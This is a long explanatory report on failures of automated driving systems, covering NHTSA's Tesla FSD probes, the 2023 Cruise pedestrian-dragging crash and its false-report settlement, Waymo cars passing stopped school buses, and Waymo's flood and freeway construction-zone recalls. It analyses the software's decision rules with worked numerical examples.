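If a car waiting at a red light suddenly accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 4 metres in the first two seconds. That may be enough to cross the stop line before a reasonably attentive driver has understood what is happening and braked. The Uber operator in Tempe had failed to watch the road for long stretches of the trip, but here NHTSA is asking whether even a driver who is watching the road could intervene in time.

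Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, though it released a software update that week (Reuters, 2025). According to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), the company says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. That position addresses who is legally responsible, but it doesn't explain why the software entered an intersection on a red light.

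Tesla's detailed answers to NHTSA were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, it asked for five more weeks, partly because it was answering two other large requests from the agency. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla's keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to analyse only about ten relevant incidents a week. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla asked for another extension on 19 February and received it the next day.

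On 4 March, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for Tesla's account of its software changes to 13 April. In another memo, dated 20 March, the agency gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its crash-by-crash answers. The investigation still appears to be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has not announced a defect finding or a recall as a result.

The agency is also investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. That investigation has moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, and Electrek reported in March 2026 that it covered nine incidents and one death. The death is not included in the figures for red lights and wrong lanes, which come from a separate investigation, although news stories sometimes confuse the two.

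### The driverless Teslas

None of this concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, called Robotaxis. They use an automated driving system, so nobody in the car is responsible for catching its mistakes. The name can mislead, because Tesla also offers rides in the San Francisco Bay Area that are not driverless. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that those cars use FSD (Supervised), which requires a driver's active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

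In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated that the petition concerned 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs, a newer Tesla model. It reported four incidents, three of them from social media videos, and no crashes or injuries.

Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suggested that NHTSA may have counted every vehicle Tesla had registered for the service in Texas, including some not yet in use. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to grant the petition and open a formal defect investigation.

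## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

A driverless taxi has no driver to get out after a crash and look under the car, so its developers have to decide in advance what it will do next. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), programmed its robotaxis to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023, one of them pulled over after a collision in San Francisco while a woman was trapped underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

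Two documents describe what the software did. One is Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to NHTSA a month after the crash. The other is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, so their judgements warrant some caution, but the timings come from the car's recordings.

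### Two collisions in three seconds

At 9:29 pm the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

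Exponent counted time from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.55 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and a swerve to the right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
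| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi covered the 20 feet in about 7 seconds, averaging about 2 mph, so it can only have reached 7.7 mph briefly.

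The robotaxi would have had to start braking the instant she landed in its lane to avoid hitting her. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds separated the two impacts.

That comparison assumes that the driver starts to respond when the Nissan hits her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that before the impact, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because its learned prediction model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers speeding up here inconsistent with California's rules on pedestrians in crosswalks.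 The software also checked whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they might collide with each other.

A more cautious approach might therefore have prevented the first impact or made it less severe. The dragging is a separate issue because it began after the robotaxi had stopped.

### Why a driverless car pulls over

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from J3016, a set of definitions published by the engineering organisation SAE. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the condition need not have the lowest possible risk.

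A car stopped in a traffic lane is stable, but another vehicle may hit it from behind or swerve into danger to get around it, and the stopped car may delay a fire engine. After a minor collision, moving to the edge of the road removes most of these risks and has little downside, and human drivers commonly do it. In a statement quoted by CalMatters (2023), Cruise said its car had tried to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues".

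Cruise may also have programmed the immediate pullover because city officials had complained for months about robotaxis that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman (2024) suggests this explanation in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, though he has no direct evidence for it.

Whether pulling over is safer depends on how likely it is that somebody is under the car. Call that probability p, and let H be the harm from moving if somebody is there. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the car if it waits in its lane, and W the harm from that crash. Leaving smaller risks aside, pulling over is the better choice only if

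p × H < q × W

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two harms are equal and that the chance of the car being hit during a one-minute wait is 1 in 10,000. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is less than 1 in 10,000. That chance is probably lower than this after a scrape with a parked van, but very likely much higher after a collision with a person the sensors have lost track of. The risk of waiting was also fairly low that night, since the robotaxi was empty and the speed limit was 25 mph.

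### How the software chose to move

Once the robotaxi's software detected a collision, it estimated what the car had hit and where. It used both estimates to assess how severe the collision was, and they affected what the car did next.

For the first, the software only had to distinguish motor vehicles and other large objects from "vulnerable road users", meaning people outside vehicles. It put anything else it could not identify in the second group. By the time of the impact, it no longer reliably classified the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect the response. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, changing classifications disrupted the software's predictions.

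The second estimate, of whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one of the sides, was wrong. The software based it on its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was then on the ground, so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this tracking detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

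A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software selected a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road and stops.

The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even though the software had the wrong impact location. Cruise called the map error a contributing factor and not a leading cause, but on Exponent's account the dragging seems to have required both errors.

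The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. It had also requested remote assistance (advice from a human elsewhere who does not steer the car) but did not wait for an answer. Staff in Arizona connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, and one of them recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning contain a different explanation. According to Quinn Emanuel, a manager planned to tell NHTSA that remote assistance had described the collision as minor, and that the car was designed to pull over after a minor collision. Remote assistance's description cannot explain the movement, because the car set off less than two seconds after the impact, before anyone in Arizona could have assessed the collision.

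A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them. But it did not classify or track them, or recognize that a person was under the car. Koopman infers that its training had not included images of legs sticking out from under a car.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement. One of the front wheels spun, and the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the others. The software, which monitors the car for malfunctions, responded to the mismatch by entering a "degraded state", in which the car has to stop. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but it took 3 seconds, and Koopman identifies it as a milder mode in which the car slows down gradually. The car came to rest with its left rear tyre on her legs.

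Without that mismatch, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. A check meant to catch mechanical and electronic faults cut the pullover short, but it still did not identify the woman as the cause of the mismatch.

### The recall and the end of the service

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the driverless software on 950 vehicles (recall 23E-086) because of a defect in the "collision detection subsystem". Cruise estimated that all 950 had the defect. It said the defect could cause a car to "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary" when a pullover was "not the desired post-collision response". Cruise said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

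Cruise updated the software in the same subsystem and stated that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not specify whether the update improved the estimate of where an impact had occurred, changed the response to a side impact, or did both.

Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so the company was only somewhat unlucky.

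The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and another senior executive decided against it. Vogt called the event an "edge case". Koopman objects that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk. He notes that people commonly count road deaths per 100 million miles. Over that distance, Cruise's own estimate implies between one and ten collisions of this kind.

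More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but the company did not mention it when it briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, or in its first two written reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. A year later, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. NHTSA closed its investigation the following month, noting that none of Cruise's automated driving software was still operating on public roads.

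### A false belief or a bad rule

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the movement was the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact. On this reading, Cruise's rule was sound, but the software applied it using incorrect information. The same rules would have kept the car still if the software had detected that the woman was in front of it. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car appears to have followed its programmed rules correctly.

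The recall is consistent with this reading, but also with others. The recalled subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response to them, and the defect Cruise described could lie in either function.

Koopman argues that the rule itself was unsafe. In his view, a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified even if the car blocks traffic.

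Exponent's evidence supports Koopman more than its stated root cause suggests. The software was already treating whatever the car had hit as a person, so its rules allowed the car to drive on after hitting a person if the impact seemed to be at the side. Even a correct estimate that the impact was at the side would not have made driving on safe, because safety depended on where the woman was afterwards, and somebody hit by the side of a car may fall in front of its rear wheels.

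The rule also relied on an estimate that was likely to be poor in this situation. Tracking had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact, and a person lying close to a car is hard for its sensors to detect. The car moved anyway on 2 October, and outsiders cannot check whether low confidence in the estimate would ever have kept it still, because Cruise redacted much of the description of how its software chose a response.

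Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened, which is close to the exception Koopman wants. Exponent did not say whether the rule was good, and its assignment did not include reviewing Cruise's wider safety systems.

With this exception, a Cruise car might also have had to wait in its lane after hitting a traffic cone, because the software counted every small object it could not identify as a vulnerable road user. If remote staff answered slowly, such stops would again block streets, which the city had already complained about. But a wait of a minute or so is better than risking driving with somebody under the car.

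The two readings are compatible. The car moved on this occasion because of the false belief and the map error. Because the exception was missing, nothing in the rules prevented those errors from injuring someone. Better tracking would make such false beliefs rarer, but it would not protect a person whom the sensors still missed.

Other companies' cars have also made matters worse by moving after a collision. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier while turning, eight months after the Cruise crash, and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, also reports that NHTSA's incident database includes cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He does not say how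 often this happens or whether the movement caused further injuries. He proposes letting NHTSA require every other company to test for a dangerous behaviour found in one company's cars, as aviation regulators do with unsafe conditions in aircraft.

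## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, like Cruise, designed its cars to keep out of other vehicles' way. In autumn 2025, that aim led some of them to drive past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions usually has to wait, even if no child is in sight.

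NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, where students were getting off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing the stop arm and the arm that keeps children from walking too close to the front bumper. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

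### How a harmless rule led to an illegal act

Waymo explained one cause in a recall filed on 10 December 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features that keep them from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is sensible, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. The same features in earlier versions of the software had not made cars drive past stopped school buses.

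A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. From then on, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as possibly in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

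This is a goal conflict, in which two aims call for different actions and the system ranks them wrongly. The cars were supposed to stay still for a school bus and also to get out of its way. These aims should almost never conflict. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus loading children will not move until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to make room.

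Waymo has not published the formula its planner uses, but a simple invented one shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. Let q be the estimated probability that the car is impeding a priority vehicle, I the cost the planner assigns to impeding one, and S the cost it assigns to driving past a bus with active signals. Waiting then has an expected cost of q × I, and the car drives on if

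q × I > S

Suppose I is 100 and S is 40. The car drives on whenever q is above 0.4.

| Software | q | Cost of waiting | Cost of driving past | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictions | 0.05 | 5 | 40 | Waits |
| New predictions | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | Drives past |
| New predictions, S raised to 200 | 0.60 | 60 | 200 | Waits |

The planner's penalties are the same in the first two rows. They were wrong all along, because driving past a loading school bus should never carry a smaller penalty than blocking somebody. But while the predictions kept q low, the car behaved correctly, and nobody watching it could have noticed the mistake. An update to a different part of the software then exposed it.

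Engineers could fix this by correcting either the predictions or the penalties. Waymo describes its remedy as a change of priorities, in which the software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. That corresponds to the last row of the table. Once S is larger than I, the car waits even if q is 1, so no error in estimating q can make it drive past. The rulebooks that Abouelazm and colleagues recommend for reward functions work on the same principle. A fixed order can give a bad result, for example if an ambulance is stuck behind the waiting car, and the recall report does not cover such cases.

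Waymo does not say whether programmers wrote these features as rules or the software learned them. Either way, on Waymo's account, the cars broke the law by acting on the priorities in their software. The developers' mistake was in how the software ranked the two aims when they seemed to conflict, not in either aim itself. The consequences of that mistake depended on a prediction.

### What the recall covers

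The recall report gives these dates, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company links to this behaviour |
| October | Engineers looking into an increase in cars passing school buses identify the cause |
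| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix when Waymo filed the report. Waymo stated that the behaviour had caused no collisions and pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a child may step out from in front of the bus too late for any car to stop.

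The first known event and the Atlanta incident have the same date but may be different events. Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes a car in Atlanta that stopped. Waymo also explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025). If so, a failure of perception caused that violation, not the car's priorities.

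People often confuse the 12 citations with the 19 violations counted by the Austin Independent School District in Texas. The district reported its count in a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The violations had occurred since the start of the school year, at an average of 1.5 per week. Bus cameras filmed them between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district counted every violation that it knew of, whatever the cause, whereas Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to the goal conflict.

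The district's count also starts about four weeks before Waymo had broadly deployed the new predictions, so the update is unlikely to explain any violations from the first weeks of term. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software's release date.

In its letter, the Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm.

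The cars involved in those five violations may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo only started installing it on 5 November and finished three days after the last of the 19 violations. The five therefore don't prove that the fix failed, but the district still had good reason to object to a reassurance sent before installation was complete.

NHTSA also put pressure on Waymo. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop operating during the hours the district had specified, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. It refused to stop operating during those hours.

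### Cars that did not stop at all

Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation does not fit the videos. He writes that in many of them the car never visibly slowed or stopped, and that in at least one it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, similarly said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all.

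A car that stops and then leaves too early fits the goal conflict well, but it would behave the same way if its software treated the stop arm as an ordinary stop sign, where a driver may go on after stopping. The goal conflict is a much weaker explanation for a car that never slows down because, according to Waymo, the conflict arose while the car was yielding to the bus.

Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the conflict, so the videos that don't fit could show other violations. If so, the recall explained only part of the problem. The software may also have failed to recognise buses' signals reliably. In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo later described its work with the district as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's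 *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That suggests its engineers thought the software could get better at recognising the lights, though the company has not said this caused any of the violations.

Koopman suggests that Waymo may have moved to a system trained as a single network, which might handle ordinary driving better but be harder to correct in unusual situations. He says this is a guess and that Waymo has revealed little about its software.

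Violations continued after 17 November, when every affected car had the fix. The district counted 20 by 1 December and reported more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. On 19 December, an adult and a child crossed in front of a Waymo car that seemed to slow without stopping completely, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Seven of the 22 videos recorded by that date showed children.

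### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violation on 12 January 2026 had a cause not mentioned in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop.

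While the Waymo car waited, three human-driven vehicles passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human-driven vehicle then passed on the car's own side of the road. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A human-driven vehicle behind it did the same. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were driven by people, and there was no crash.

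The car had stopped, requested help when its software was uncertain and, unlike Cruise's car in San Francisco, waited for the reply. It had behaved correctly until it received that reply, which was wrong.

The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could have meant that the worker thought either was false. The worker may also have had a poor view of the bus. If the worker could see the other traffic, four vehicles driving past might have suggested that the signals were off.

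Waymo maintains that remote workers advise its cars and do not drive them. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend and states that the car remains in control and does not rely solely on the worker's input. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published five weeks after the incident, repeats the point. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that members of Congress had been asking about remote workers abroad, some of them in the Philippines. The worker in this case, however, was in the United States.

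If the car weighs an answer against what its own sensors detect, one wrong "No" need not settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives an 80% probability that the bus has active signals, and that remote workers answer 2% of such questions wrongly in either direction. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 0.075

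The answer is strong evidence and lowers the probability that the school bus is active from 80% to about 7.5%. But driving on would still mean passing an active school bus about once in every 13 such cases. Waiting usually takes less than a minute, while driving past could kill a child, so 7.5% is far too high to justify driving on. A car designed to be cautious would stay where it was or send the question to a second worker. The NTSB has not published the confidence level of the Waymo car's software or how much weight the software gave to the reply.

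The worker answered a question of fact rather than ordering the car to drive, and the car's software started driving in response. As with the homework order in Turing's example, the words had an effect only because of how people had built the machine. Preventing a repeat therefore requires considering both the worker's mistake and the software design that let the car act on a single reply.

NHTSA had asked about this part of the design before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, the agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria either the car or a remote worker could use to decide to proceed.

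The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. It could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24. The board has not announced a probable cause. It is also investigating an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), one on 25 March. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries, but that incident does not seem to have involved a school bus.

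### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, and may then demand a new or wider recall. NHTSA closed its 2025 investigation in favour of the query. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency stated that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. It wants to find out what caused them.

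The agency has not found that the fix failed, and its statement does not mean that violations became more frequent. Waymo finished installing the fix only 13 weeks after the start of the Austin school year, and nearly a year then passed before the query. Because the period after the fix was longer, most of the incidents could fall in it even if they had become rarer.

Figures from Austin suggest that violations became rarer there, at least at first. The school district recorded 19 in the 12 weeks to 14 November, but at most five in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January. The weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to at most about 0.6, although schools were closed for part of the second period. The fall supports Waymo's statement that its cars had improved, but violations continued, so the fix was incomplete.

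Those figures also make NHTSA's statement harder to interpret, because far more of the known Austin violations came before the fix than after. NHTSA's count probably includes incidents that no school district has made public. The agency referred to a large number of reports but kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Without the total and the dates, outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed.

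The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If that is correct, it is encouraging, since the new school year was well under way by November. But part of the period was the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known event in the recall. Camera enforcement also varies by place, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence where buses have no cameras.

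Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that he was confident they outperformed human drivers. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it installed cameras on its buses in 2024.

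Koopman uses the same kind of figures to criticize Waymo, dividing 24 violations by roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If it met 12 times as many stopped buses, its violation rate per bus would be about the same.

The district's assistant police chief has a stronger argument about repeat offences. He said that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars share their software, so an engineer can correct a fault in every car, but until then any car can repeat it. In that respect the fleet is more like one driver with 24 violations than 200 drivers.

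A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group of drivers encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered one.

### Why one fix could not stop all the violations

The violations differ in what the cars had been told and in what would have prevented them:

| | Conflicting aims | Wrong answer | Unexplained violations |
|---|---|---|---|
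| Instruction | Stay stopped for school buses; do not impede priority vehicles | "No" from a remote worker | Not known |
| Did the car comply? | With its software's priorities, but not with the law | Apparently, with the answer | Not known |
| Why it was unsafe | The software ranked the aims wrongly | The answer was false and the car acted on it | Not known |
| Likely remedy | Rank staying stopped first | Better answers, and more caution about acting on a single "No" | Depends on the cause |

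The November fix would probably not have helped on 12 January. A rule that prioritizes staying stopped applies only if the software concludes that the car is facing a school bus with active signals, and that condition no longer held once the software accepted the worker's "No". Better answers from remote workers cannot help when the car does not send them a question, and neither remedy helps when the car's cameras miss the lights.

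A bus's camera records the same violation whatever caused the car to pass. Waymo may therefore have fully fixed the fault described in its recall while its cars kept passing stopped buses for other reasons. To find out, NHTSA would need to know, for each later incident, what the car detected, whether it requested help, and what it predicted the bus would do.

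## Waymo robotaxis in floods, construction zones and a power cut

Waymo issued two recalls in 2026, one over flooded roads and the other over construction zones on freeways. In them, it disclosed some information about whether the software had detected the hazard before the car drove on, which outsiders don't have for many of the school-bus violations. A few months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had led to a different problem, when Waymo's cars blocked streets because they were driving cautiously.

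### Floods: slowing down instead of stopping

On 20 April 2026, 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at San Antonio's airport, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away. Waymo later recovered it and suspended service in the city, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

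The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, the vehicles might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

The software had therefore detected the water, but its response was too weak. Slowing down is sensible in most uncertain situations because it gives the sensors more time and makes a collision less severe. It helps much less with deep water, which can sweep away a slow car too.

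Suppose a planner gives a penalty of 1,000 points for losing a car in a flood and 20 for an unnecessary stop (the numbers are invented). If the software estimates a 10% chance that the water is too deep, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points at any speed, so the car should stop. Now suppose the hazard is a cardboard box with a 10% chance of containing something solid. Hitting a solid object would carry a penalty of 1,000 points at full speed but only 50 at a crawl. Creeping forward therefore has an expected penalty of 5 points, so slowing down is better than stopping. A planner that responds to both hazards in the same way will get one of them wrong.

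Waymo has not explained why its cars responded this way on faster roads, and it left the space for the cause on the recall form blank. Its developers may have worried that a car stopped in a fast lane could be hit from behind, and Cruise's developers may have had the same worry when they programmed cars to pull over, but this is a guess.

The recall report also doesn't establish whether perception was partly to blame. Detecting water is easier than judging its depth. The software may have driven on slowly because it wrongly estimated that the water was probably shallow, or it may have estimated that the water was probably deep and still chosen the wrong action. Waymo has published only that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water, which is consistent with either explanation.

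A car can also be too cautious about water. In early May, a Waymo car blocked traffic on a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through. If Waymo made its cars stop for less water, fewer would drive into floods but more would block traffic. Better estimates of the water's depth could reduce both mistakes.

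Waymo first responded by trying to keep its cars away from floods. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. That protects a car even if its software still responds badly to water, but only where Waymo correctly predicts a flood.

Despite the limits, online videos in May showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and Waymo paused its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. Waymo had previously believed it could fix the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). The newspaper does not say whether the software or the water stopped the cars.

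Waymo does not seem to have a final remedy yet. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing one. A few days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that the remedy was still in development, and Waymo does not appear to have filed the amended report since.

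### Construction zones: missed or ranked too low

The other recall, 26E035, covered the 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Construction crews close freeway lanes with signs and cones, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past them:

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
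| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo was already operating with the recall fix |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |

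Waymo says its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs, which is a failure of perception. It is less definite about the Bay Area. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If it gave priority to the wrong hazard, for example by moving a car between the cones to get away from a truck, it made the same kind of mistake as in the goal conflict over school buses.

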